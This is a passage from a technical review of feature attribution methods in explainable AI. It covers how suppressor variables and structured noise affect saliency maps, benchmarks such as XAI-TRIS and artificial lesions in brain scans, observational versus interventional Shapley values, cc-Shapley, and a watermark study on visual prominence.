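Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four attribution methods, leaving out LIME, SHAP and LRP among others, and only a few networks and noise levels for images and sound. They also point out that the useful information in their data was generally confined to an isolated region or channel, so a network did not have to combine the object with its surroundings, or the command with another channel. The results therefore support conclusions about distractors that are separate from the signal, but not about noise that covers it.

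Later tests of that other case suggest the opposite. Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced random noise with smoothed noise laid over a faint shape, and every method except their own performed worse. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) found that precision tended to fall when the background was correlated.

Results from ResNet-50 also may not apply to image networks in general. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. It also found that some apparent gains in locating objects largely disappeared under a stricter, pixel-by-pixel evaluation. Scores based on boxes may therefore overstate such gains, although the study did not examine *ChaosMining*.

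No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between static and flowers. Repeating it would not be difficult, because Shi and colleagues have published all four sets of images and four sets of recordings, including the recordings that no network could learn. A repeat with more transformers would be particularly useful, since the two in the original study account for some of the clearest exceptions.

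## The case that structured noise misleads explanations

Stefan Haufe and colleagues in Berlin have argued since 2013 that structured noise leads explanations to mark the wrong features. They agree that models filter such noise well, but they think this filtering causes the problem. To subtract noise that overlaps the signal, a model has to measure the noise somewhere else, so it gives weight to pixels that contain only that noise. An attribution method that follows the model's weights will then mark those pixels too.

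### Better filters, worse maps

Haufe and colleagues started from two uses of brain recordings. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient only has to extract a signal as accurately as possible, by whatever method. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal comes from. Classifier weights are designed to extract the signal, but researchers were also reading them as maps of where it comes from. A surgeon who read them that way might cut in the wrong place.

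The same mistake can happen with time instead of place. Suppose a classifier detects the brain's response to a flash from two readings, one just before the flash and one just after. The difference between the readings is more informative than the later one alone, because subtracting the earlier reading removes activity that was already under way. The classifier may therefore give both readings large weights, and someone who took the weights as a record of the response would conclude that the response began before the flash.

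The problem gets worse as the filter gets better. The table shows the best filter applied to two features, each with a noise variance of 1. Only feature 1 contains a signal, which has strength 1.

| Noise correlation | Accuracy | Best weights (up to scale) | Feature 2's share of gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | (1, 0) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | (1, −0.5) | 33% |
| 0.8 | 95% | (1, −0.8) | 44% |
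| 0.95 | 99.9% | (1, −0.95) | 49% |

With random noise, the saliency map is exactly right and the model is wrong on about one input in six. With a noise correlation of 0.95, the model is almost never wrong, but the map gives nearly half of the importance to a feature that contains no signal.

### What common methods return for a linear model

For a linear model, F(x) = w·x, the derivative with respect to feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so gradient saliency returns the same map, the sizes of the weights, for every input. Integrated gradients multiplies this derivative by the feature's difference from the baseline, which gives wᵢxᵢ if the baseline is zero. Ablating one feature at a time also gives wᵢxᵢ, because setting xᵢ to zero lowers the output by that amount.

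*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proved that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline and a common form of LRP also reduce to wᵢxᵢ in a linear model. So do Shapley values, because each feature adds the same amount to the output regardless of which features were added before it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, counts this agreement in the methods' favour, but if wᵢxᵢ is misleading, all of these methods are misleading in the same way.

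To see how that can happen, write the input as x = p + q, where p is what the signal adds to each feature and q is what the distractor adds. The output is

w·x = w·p + w·q

A filter that cancels the distractor makes w·q zero. The map, however, shows each feature's product before the model adds them up. Feature i gets wᵢpᵢ + wᵢqᵢ, and the terms wᵢqᵢ are generally not zero, even though they sum to zero.

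In the heartbeat recording, the two sensors measure s + d and d, and the filter (1, −1) recovers the brain signal s. The table shows the map for several values of the heartbeat d, with s fixed at 1.

| Heartbeat d | Input x | Output | Map (wᵢxᵢ) | Second sensor's share of absolute importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0% |
| 3 | (4, 3) | 1 | (4, −3) | 43% |
| −3 | (−2, −3) | 1 | (−2, 3) | 60% |
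| 30 | (31, 30) | 1 | (31, −30) | 49% |

The map changes a great deal even though the model's output stays the same. With d = 3, the first sensor's score of 4 combines 1 from the brain and 3 from the heart, and the second sensor's −3 comes entirely from the heart. With d = −3, the only sensor that records the brain appears to count against the right answer, while the sensor that records only the heart appears to support it. The scores still add up to the output in every row, so checking their sum would not reveal the problem.

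Averaging over many inputs can help, since the heartbeat and the second sensor's signed scores both average zero. But researchers usually take absolute values first, and these don't cancel. Ablating both sensors together would also avoid the problem, because the output would fall by exactly 1 regardless of the heartbeat.

### Two features, method by method

In 2023, Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the outputs of more than a dozen explanation methods on a problem of this kind. The answer is +1 or −1 and appears only in feature 1. The noise in the two features has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The best weights are α for feature 1 and −αcσ₁/σ₂ for feature 2, where α is positive and scales the weight vector to length 1. The table shows what the main methods assign to feature 2, the suppressor.

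| Method | What it measures | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, LIME | Size of the weight (for LIME, approximately and up to scale) | α\|c\|σ₁/σ₂ |
| Integrated gradients | Weight times distance from the baseline x₂′ | −α(cσ₁/σ₂)(x₂ − x₂′) |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | Weight times value | −α(cσ₁/σ₂)x₂ |
| SHAP, allowing for correlation | Average contribution, with missing features estimated from known ones | Not zero in general if c ≠ 0 |
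| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | α²c²σ₁² |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled between inputs | 2α²c²σ₁² |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the input that reverses the answer | Changes x₂ as well as x₁ if c ≠ 0 |
| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | 0 |
| M-plot | Average output among inputs with the same value of the feature | 0 |
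| FIRM | Spread of the M-plot | 0 |

(For integrated gradients, the paper prints a formula with squared feature values that doesn't follow from its own definition of the method. The formula in the table does follow, and it supports the same conclusion.)

When the noise is uncorrelated, every method in the table gives the suppressor zero importance. Its false importance grows with the correlation c, at a rate that depends on the method. If both features have a noise variance of 1, then at c = 0.4 the suppressor gets 40% of the informative feature's score under gradient saliency, but only 13% under permutation importance. At c = 0.8, it gets 80% and 33%.

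Keeping only the highest-scoring features wouldn't solve the problem. The suppressor's weight is |c|σ₁/σ₂ times the informative feature's weight, so the suppressor can get the larger weight if σ₂ is small enough, as in the 2013 example with weights proportional to (1, 2).

Methods that multiply the weight by the value are less affected by this, because they multiply a quiet feature's large weight by small values. With a zero baseline, the root-mean-square score of the suppressor is |c|σ₁/√(1 + σ₁²) times that of the informative feature, which is always less than 1. These methods therefore rank the two features correctly on average, but they can still reverse the order on a single input, as they did for the heartbeat of −3.

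If x₂ rises by one unit and x₁ stays fixed, the output changes by −αcσ₁/σ₂. In the data, however, a one-unit rise in x₂ comes with an average rise of cσ₁/σ₂ in x₁, which cancels that change. The pattern, the M-plot and FIRM give zero because they measure how the output varies when the features move together as they do in the data. Gradient saliency and permutation importance measure how it varies when one feature moves without the other.

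Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the training data's statistics, including its correlations. That can't be the whole explanation, since the second version of SHAP also uses the correlations and still marks the suppressor. This version averages x₂'s contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. x₂ contributes nothing when it is added first, because on its own it doesn't help to predict the output, but it contributes when it is added after x₁, because it shows how much of x₁ is noise.

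Researchers also use pixel flipping to test other attribution methods. They remove the features that a method scored highest and check how much worse the model's predictions get. Removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a method that marks suppressors can do well on this test. The test therefore doesn't help detect that a method marks suppressors, which may or may not be a problem.

### The linear benchmark

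Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed the rule that a feature marked by a map is a false positive if the feature has no statistical link to the answer. The rule is a minimum requirement, since a model may ignore some features that do have such a link. It depends only on the data, so anyone who generates the data knows which features a map may mark.

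Their main argument for the rule is that people already assume it when they read an explanation. The paper that introduced LIME describes a model that predicts flu, with sneezing and headache highlighted as evidence. It suggests that a doctor could use the highlighted symptoms to decide whether to trust the prediction. Wilming and colleagues object that a feature LIME highlights could be a suppressor. The doctor might then believe in a link to the disease that doesn't exist, or might know there is no link and stop trusting a model that works well.

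To measure how often this happens, they reused the 8-by-8 layout of the 2013 simulation, with the signal in the two left corners and the distractor in the two upper ones, so any importance in the right half of the image was a false positive. Every pixel also had background noise, correlated at random with the noise in other pixels. The signal made up at most 8% of the mixture, and the distractor and background noise made up the rest in equal parts. For each of five signal strengths, the team generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each set and tested them on the other 200. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect.

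They scored the maps in two ways. The first score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets more importance than a randomly chosen pixel without signal. Chance level is 0.5. For the second score, they set a threshold that excludes at least 90% of the pixels without signal and measured the share of pixels above it that hold signal. This score hardly penalises a map for missing some signal pixels, which is appropriate because a model may use only some of them.

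LIME and permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, barely better than chance, even when the classifier was almost perfect. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and only methods that use patterns or similar statistics came close to a perfect score. In the example maps, permutation importance and LRP gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which held signal but no distractor, than to the upper right, which held distractor but no signal. This is probably because scores from these methods grow with how much a pixel varies as well as with its weight, and the distractor was far stronger than the signal.

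In a further experiment, they removed the signal from the lower left corner, so that the distractor covered all of the remaining signal. The classifiers then had to rely more on the upper right corner to subtract the distractor, and their accuracy fell slightly. For the methods that suppressors affect, the share of signal pixels above the threshold fell considerably. The theory predicts this, although there were also fewer signal pixels to find, only 8 out of 64.

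The benchmark is good evidence that false positives of this kind can be large. It doesn't compare structured noise with random noise, because the noise was structured in every condition. Wilming and colleagues say that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

### XAI-TRIS: shapes on noise

Clark and colleagues made the comparison with random noise in XAI-TRIS, and extended it to networks that are not linear. Their shapes are tetrominoes, the four-block pieces of the game Tetris, and the model has to tell a T from an L. The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. There are four tasks:

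- In the linear task, the image has either a T near the top left corner or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- The multiplicative task has the same layout, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it. It changes how strongly the noise varies in its area.
- In the third task, the shape is smaller, and it can appear anywhere in the image and in any of four rotations.
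- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The answer depends on whether the two match.

Each combination of task and background has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, 90% of them for training. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model on the linear task, and trained both a network with four fully connected layers and a small convolutional network on all four tasks. They applied sixteen attribution methods, including LIME, LRP, several versions of SHAP, and every method in the *ChaosMining* tests except patch ablation. For comparison, they made four kinds of map that don't depend on the model: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge detectors, the Sobel and Laplace filters.

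The correct map marks the pixels of the shape. In the linear and multiplicative tasks it marks the places of both shapes, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. The 2021 rule fails on the XOR task, where a pixel in the T is equally likely to be bright or dark whatever the answer is. No single pixel has a statistical link to the answer, so the rule would forbid marking any of them. Clark and colleagues therefore also accept pixels that the researchers tied to the answer when they designed the data.

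They used three scores, all based on absolute importance:

- Precision takes as many of the top-scoring pixels as the correct map has, and measures what share of them are correct.
- The earth mover's distance treats importance as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to turn the map into the correct one. The score is 1 minus the average distance that the earth has to travel, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. A map of the right shape that lay 9 pixels off target would score about 0.9.
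- Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on the correct pixels. The rest is false-positive attribution. A map that marked a single pixel of the shape and nothing else would get a perfect 1.

In most cases, explanations were worse with smoothed noise than with white noise. The clearest drop was in importance mass when the shapes could appear anywhere, meaning a larger share of the importance fell on the background. Smoothed noise did not make the networks less accurate. In the linear task, all three models classified 87% to 91% of test images correctly with white noise and at least 99.9% with smoothed noise. Clark and colleagues conclude that the smoothed background pixels act as suppressors, and that most methods can't distinguish them from pixels of the shape.

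That reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. Clark and colleagues set the strength of the shapes separately for each task and background, so the images differ in more than the type of noise. They also didn't test images in which smoothed noise surrounded the shape without running underneath it. Those images would have equally structured backgrounds but no suppressors, so they would show whether structure alone is enough to spoil the maps.

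The edge detectors did surprisingly well, and with smoothed noise the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the XOR task and the moving-shapes task. Like other edge detectors, it hardly responds to a smooth background but responds strongly at the edges of a shape. The scoring did not favour it, because when Clark and colleagues tested the earth mover's score on four made-up maps, the one that marked only a shape's outline came last. Their result shows that the attribution methods missed shapes that were easy to find, but it does not show that suppressors were the cause.

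The choice of network also made a large difference to the explanations. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, the fully connected network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly and the convolutional network 100%, but explanations of the convolutional network were much better. Both networks were given the same images, so the noise can't account for this difference on its own. A convolutional network detects the same features everywhere in an image, which suits shapes that move around. In the multiplicative and XOR tasks, where the shapes stay in place, explanations of the fully connected network were relatively better.

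Clark and colleagues found no method that was best throughout. They acknowledge that they tested only one network of each type, and that the moving shapes had to be more visible than objects in most real images for the networks to learn at all. LIME produced no sensible maps in any task at this image size, though it did better in an earlier version with 8-by-8 images. In that version, which used smaller networks and different data sets, the Laplace filter was the best method with moving shapes.

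### Artificial lesions in brain scans

The shapes in XAI-TRIS are simple and the smoothed noise is artificial. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, used real magnetic resonance scans instead. They took slices from scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and multiplied three to five artificial lesions into each, at random places in the brain. The lesions resembled the bright spots that doctors see in ageing brains. The lesions in each slice were either all roundish or all irregular, and the network had to classify the slice by their shape.

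The brain is an overlapping distractor here, because the tissue around a lesion continues underneath it, so that tissue could act as a suppressor.

Oliveira and colleagues started with VGG-16 networks already trained either to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs or to tell women's brain scans from men's. They then retrained between one and all five of each network's blocks of convolutional layers on the lesions. All the networks with more than one retrained block reached over 90% accuracy. They used precision as the score, measured on 2,371 slices that every network classified correctly.

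Many of the maps located most of the lesions, but even for accurate networks, the maps ranged from very good to very poor between slices. More accurate networks tended to have better maps, as Shi and colleagues also found. Among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans had better maps under every explanation method than those first trained on photographs.

The study shows that maps can be unreliable on realistic images with an overlapping distractor, but it is weak evidence that suppressors are the reason. It includes no slices with a random background for comparison. Oliveira and colleagues also favour a simpler explanation for the effect of the earlier training, which is that networks trained on photographs still contain detectors for things like cats and dogs, and these interfere with the maps. The networks trained on brain scans also seemed to mark less of the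 surrounding anatomy. If subtracting that anatomy were the main cause of false positives, these networks might have been expected to mark more of it, because they had learned it best.

The group has acknowledged part of this difficulty in *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a public platform where researchers could test new attribution methods on all three benchmarks. They note that neither XAI-TRIS nor the brain scans specify exactly which pixels act as suppressors, or how strongly. Only the linear benchmark does, with its fixed distractor in the upper right corner.

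## The case that a distractor the model uses should be marked

Haufe and colleagues consider it an error to assign importance to a suppressor. Other researchers think an explanation should describe the model, and a model that subtracts noise does depend on the feature that measures the noise.

In the heartbeat recording, one sensor (the brain sensor) picks up both the brain signal and the heartbeat, and the other (the heart sensor) picks up the heartbeat but not the brain signal. When random noise brings the correlation between the two sensors' noise to 0.8, removing the heart sensor lowers the best achievable accuracy from 95% to 84%, even though that sensor alone predicts no better than chance. If the heart sensor came loose and returned unrelated noise of the same strength, accuracy would fall to 78%, because the classifier would keep subtracting readings that no longer cancel the heartbeat.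 A technician maintaining the device needs to know that the classifier depends on the heart sensor, and a map that left that sensor blank would hide this.

### Explaining the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put this view in causal terms. They treat an algorithm's inputs as the causes of its output, whatever causes what outside the computer. They therefore distinguish a true feature, such as the patient's heartbeat, from the number that reaches the algorithm. If the patient's heart beats harder and both readings rise by one unit, the output of the classifier with weights (1, −0.8) rises by only 0.2. If someone raises only the heart sensor's reading by one unit, the output falls by 0.8. Janzing and colleagues define importance by the second kind of change, which alters the input but not the heartbeat.

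*Robust learning from corrupted EEG with dynamic spatial filtering* (2021) applies the same idea to real brain recordings. Its network scores each channel as it filters, and the paper explains that a score measures how useful the channel is given the others, not how clean it is. A badly corrupted channel can score highly if the same noise also appears, more weakly, in other channels.

On this view, a map should at a minimum not mark what the model ignores. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) calls explanations that do so "undeniably bad". You can't tell what a model ignores from the data alone. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a network reached 100% accuracy using only features in the corner of the image, and ignored the ones in the centre that the researchers had meant it to learn. The researchers therefore designed networks by hand, as well as data, so they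 knew which features each network used.

### True to the model or true to the data

The best-known form of this debate is about two versions of Shapley values, which fill in missing features differently. The interventional version treats the features as independent, while the observational version estimates the missing ones from the known ones.

In the noise-free form of the example, the brain sensor reads s + d, the heart sensor reads d, and the model subtracts the heart reading from the brain reading. Let s and d be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that s is 1 and d is 2, so the readings are 3 and 2. The interventional scores are 3 for the brain sensor and −2 for the heart sensor. The observational scores depend on the expected value of s given the readings included so far. This is 0 with no readings or with the heart reading alone, 1.5 with the brain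 reading alone, and 1 with both. Averaging each sensor's contribution over the two orders in which the readings can be added gives scores of 1.25 for the brain sensor and −0.25 for the heart sensor.

Janzing and colleagues object to the observational version because it can mark features the model doesn't use. In their example, two binary features are always equal and the model returns the value of the first. The observational version gives both features the same score, although the second doesn't affect the model's output.

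Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, then set each applicant's features to their average values, one at a time, in the order of their scores. Following the interventional scores lowered the predicted risk much faster. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. But it does show that the interventional score is more useful to an applicant who wants to change the bank's prediction.

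For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Observational scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they spread credit over the whole group. Interventional scores also improved when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the observational scores took six hours to prepare.

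Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations are best kept true to the model for most uses, and true to the data for discovery. But neither kind of explanation gives the heart sensor a score of zero. They use "true to the data" to mean respecting the correlations between features, which is a weaker requirement than the one Haufe and colleagues set.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues call the 2021 rule about false positives the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if

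feature j gets significant importance ⇒ feature j and the answer are not statistically independent

This is only a minimum requirement, and even a completely blank map would meet it.

One of their arguments is that it's unclear what "using" a feature means. If x₁ is the answer minus x₂, the best model adds the two features, which makes its output statistically independent of x₂. It then seems odd to say that the model bases its decision on x₂. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between changing x₂ in the world and changing the number fed into the model largely resolves this. The first also changes x₁ and leaves the output the same, while the second changes the output.

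Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that the same weights would mean something different if the features were independent. The model would then be combining two sources of information about the answer instead of removing noise. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which of these a model is doing.

The property also has a cost, as the XOR task showed: it rules out features that determine the answer only in combination.

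In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) list several definitions of an irrelevant feature, without choosing one, and work out when the definitions agree. The table applies the main ones to the heart sensor.

| A feature is irrelevant if... | Is the heart sensor irrelevant? |
|---|---|
| it is statistically independent of the answer | Yes |
| it is independent of the answer once the other features are known | No |
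| the best model without it predicts equally well | No |
| the model's output never depends on it | No |
| setting it to another value would not change the answer in the world | Yes |

Raskutti and colleagues don't regard these as competing estimates of one quantity, and they warn against comparing methods in a benchmark unless the methods target the same definition.

### Which criterion fits which purpose

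Only some uses of explanation methods require the association property, though Haufe and colleagues list three purposes for these methods and argue that all three require it.

A developer who is debugging a model may want to know which inputs it depends on, for example to remove the others or to guard against a broken sensor. The model criterion is the right one for this purpose, since removing the heart sensor would lower accuracy by 11 points. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to remove unused features, and Wilming and colleagues conceded in 2021 that knowing which inputs influence the output can be useful for debugging.

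Looking for confounds requires both criteria, because a confound does harm only if it is linked to the answer in the training data and the model uses it. Checking a model's use of a protected attribute requires both too. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be exploiting a link between sex and past ratings, or it may be removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. An auditor would probably want to know which, but either could produce a high score.

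**Scientific discovery.** A neuroscientist who wants to know where a brain signal comes from needs the association criterion, because a high score for the heart sensor would mislead them. But the criterion is only a filter. It lets through features linked to the answer by a confound, and it excludes pairs of genes that matter only in combination, which are among the things researchers hope complex models will discover.

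If the aim is to advise people on how to change the model's output, as it was for the loan applicants, the model criterion is the right one. Even so, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that for a broad class of methods whose scores add up to the output, a positive score doesn't generally mean that raising the feature would raise the output. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) recommends gradients when the data are continuous and the model is differentiable.

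Neither criterion is enough to advise someone on what to change in the world, because that requires knowing what causes what. Changing the heart sensor's reading changes what the classifier decodes, but not what the patient's brain is doing. Changing a feature that is linked to the answer can be just as useless, since treating a symptom of a genetic condition doesn't cure the condition.

### Suppression as collider bias

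In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) try to build such knowledge into the scores, starting from the causal structure behind suppression. The brain signal and the heartbeat are independent, but both affect the brain sensor. A variable with two such causes is called a collider, and learning its value makes the causes dependent, an effect known as collider bias. For example, a high sensor reading probably means a strong brain signal if the heart is quiet, but if the heart is beating hard, the heartbeat already explains the reading.

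Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose G follows the equation

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate, so C is a pure suppressor.

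Suppose the test shows a glucose level of 130. Without any information about breakfast, the probability of diabetes is 18%. It rises to 99% if the patient ate little (C = 20), because breakfast can't account for the reading, and falls below 0.1% if the patient ate a lot (C = 100).

An ordinary Shapley value averages what breakfast adds in two situations. Breakfast adds nothing when nothing else is known, but when glucose is known, it moves the probability from 18% to one of the two extremes. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that it protects against diabetes.

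The new method, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. To score a feature Xⱼ in the context of a set of other features S, it uses

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where E is the expected value and do(S) means that someone sets the features in S to given values, as in an experiment, instead of observing them. It then averages over contexts with the usual Shapley weights.

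If someone sets the glucose value by hand, it no longer reveals anything about diabetes or breakfast. Breakfast then adds nothing, so its score is zero. Nothing else in the example causes breakfast, so setting breakfast's value has the same effect on the calculation as observing it, and glucose keeps its ordinary score. The table shows the scores in percentage points for a glucose level of 130.

| | Small breakfast (C = 20) | Large breakfast (C = 100) |
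|---|---|---|
| Shapley, breakfast | +40.8 | −8.8 |
| Shapley, glucose | +43.6 | −6.1 |
| cc-Shapley, breakfast | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley, glucose | +43.6 | −6.1 |

Martin and Haufe say that the information about breakfast now counts towards the importance of glucose. In this example, though, the glucose score already included it, and the new method only drops the score for breakfast. As a result, the scores no longer add up to the full change in probability. With the small breakfast, the probability rises 84 points above the average of 15%, but the cc-Shapley scores account for only about half of that.

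cc-Shapley can still detect features that matter only together, as when the answer depends on whether two binary features match, because it evaluates each feature in the context of the others. It also handles features that are both informative and suppressors. In a second synthetic example, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes but also directly affects blood glucose. Ordinary Shapley values made a high index look protective, while cc-Shapley gave it the expected positive score.

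All this requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which. Data alone usually isn't enough to infer one, although Martin and Haufe did so in a test on 3,000 simulated linear systems, whose type of noise made this possible. They also assume that the graph includes every cause shared by several of its variables. Even the two-sensor example breaks this assumption if the graph contains only the sensors and the signal, because it then leaves out the heart, which affects both sensors.

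Martin and Haufe acknowledge that the number of contexts grows very quickly with the number of features, and that each context requires fitting new models. They also say cc-Shapley doesn't suit images as it stands, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next. Since the formula uses the true answer Y rather than a particular model's output, a technician can't use cc-Shapley to find out which sensors an existing classifier needs.

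### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is mostly about which question an explanation should answer. Both sides can accept that the heart sensor holds no information about the brain signal, that the classifier gives it a large weight, and that accuracy falls without it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed" because the methods rest on different assumptions. Haufe and colleagues also accept that a correct explanation can be defined in several ways.

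*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), however, is wrong to argue that a feature without information about the label can't help to predict it, and so should get no importance. The heart sensor is a counterexample. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* makes a similar assumption when it says that methods that measure contributions to performance should not highlight features independent of the label. This assumption is reasonable for its example, a white border added to random images, but not for suppressors.

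Wilming and colleagues assume that people take a highlighted feature to be linked to the answer, which is still an open question. If they are right, a score that describes the model accurately could still mislead most of its users. An experiment with users would be better evidence on this question than the flu example from the LIME paper.

Those who think an explanation should mark whatever the model uses have no agreed test of whether a score describes the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that if tests rank the same explanations differently, the choice of test partly decides which explanation ranks highest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which scores must predict what happens when someone alters the input, and the alterations must be of a kind included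 in the model's training. This partly answers the other side's objection that correlated features don't vary independently in real data.

Whichever criterion users prefer, current maps don't let them tell a suppressor from a confound. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs in which a watermark was either more common on dogs or equally common on both. Which of the two it was explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance that five attribution methods gave the watermark.

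As a second test, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that an attribution method marks and that are also linked to the answer in the data. This can help by excluding suppressors such as the heart sensor, but it would also exclude features that matter only in combination. It would keep both genuine symptoms and confounds such as a watermark, so someone who knows the subject would still have to tell them apart. The test is also hard to apply pixel by pixel in photographs, because there may be no single pixel clearly linked to the answer when an object's position varies.

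## The case that explanations follow whatever stands out in the image

The dispute over suppressors matters only if attribution maps respond to what a model has learned. In *Feature salience*, published in February 2026, Clark and colleagues argue that the maps mostly show visual prominence. In their experiments, the maps assigned importance mainly to whatever was bright or sharply outlined in the test image, and the model's training made much less difference.

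### The tag on the horse pictures

The study revisits a well-known success for attribution methods. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to a classifier that recognised objects in photographs. On some horse pictures, LRP assigned most of the importance to the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

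Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifier by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier became much less sure of its answer, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". The classifier clearly used the tag. But LRP might also have marked the tag if it had been equally common in car pictures, simply because lettering stands out.

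In the same paper, the team also trained a neural network on these photographs, and for that network LRP marked the horse and rider. Cutting out the tag left the network's decision virtually unchanged. Visual prominence alone can't explain why LRP gave such different maps of the same pictures for the two classifiers. But the comparison is imperfect, because the first classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method that works very differently from a neural network.

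The team later sorted the network's maps into groups and found that the network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the mostly plain blue padding at the edges of the image. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. Such padding hardly stands out, so LRP can at least sometimes reveal that a model relies on something inconspicuous.

### The watermark study

Clark and colleagues ran the missing comparison with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels. They made three versions of the collection. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent white watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each had the watermark, and in the third version none did. For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

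They then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five attribution methods. Three were integrated gradients, gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and deconvolution (which passes the output back through the network and keeps only positive values at each step). The other two were LRP-ε, which is close to the basic form of LRP, and LRP-αβ, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

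The score was the average importance of the watermark's pixels divided by the average for the whole picture. The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels, so a score of 1 means it gets 12% of the total importance, and a score of 2 means 24%. The highest possible score is about 8.3.

Clark and colleagues set out what they would expect to see if importance mainly reflected each of four things.

| Importance reflects... | Expected scores for the watermarked area |
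|---|---|
| Information about the class | Much higher for class-linked models than for the others, whether or not the test picture has the watermark |
| Suppression | Higher for balanced models than for models that never saw the watermark |
| Novelty | High only for models that never saw the watermark |
| Visual prominence | High for all models when the test picture has the watermark, with little difference between them |

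They also allowed for a mixture of these or none of them. The next table gives the scores for watermarked pictures, averaged over cats and dogs. The last two rows use no model.

| Method | Class-linked | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
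| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Pixel values of the picture | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For pictures without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 with every attribution method and every kind of training. Visual prominence fits these results best. The suppression hypothesis predicted the wrong order for the last two columns, and novelty can't explain why the watermark still received extra importance in models that had often been exposed to it. The results were similar when the watermark appeared at a random place in each picture.

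The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained from 45% (for deconvolution) to 67% (for LRP-ε) of the variation in scores. Which of the three kinds of training a model had received explained 8% to 31%, mostly because the watermark scored highest in models trained without it. The difference between class-linked and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%.

That last figure makes the effect of the class link look smaller than it was. The calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark, so the large gap between those two groups counts as variation that training fails to explain. The published averages and standard errors imply that the class link explains roughly 10% to 20% of the variation among watermarked pictures alone, depending on the method. The class link was also only partial, whereas the watermark in a test picture was either present or absent.

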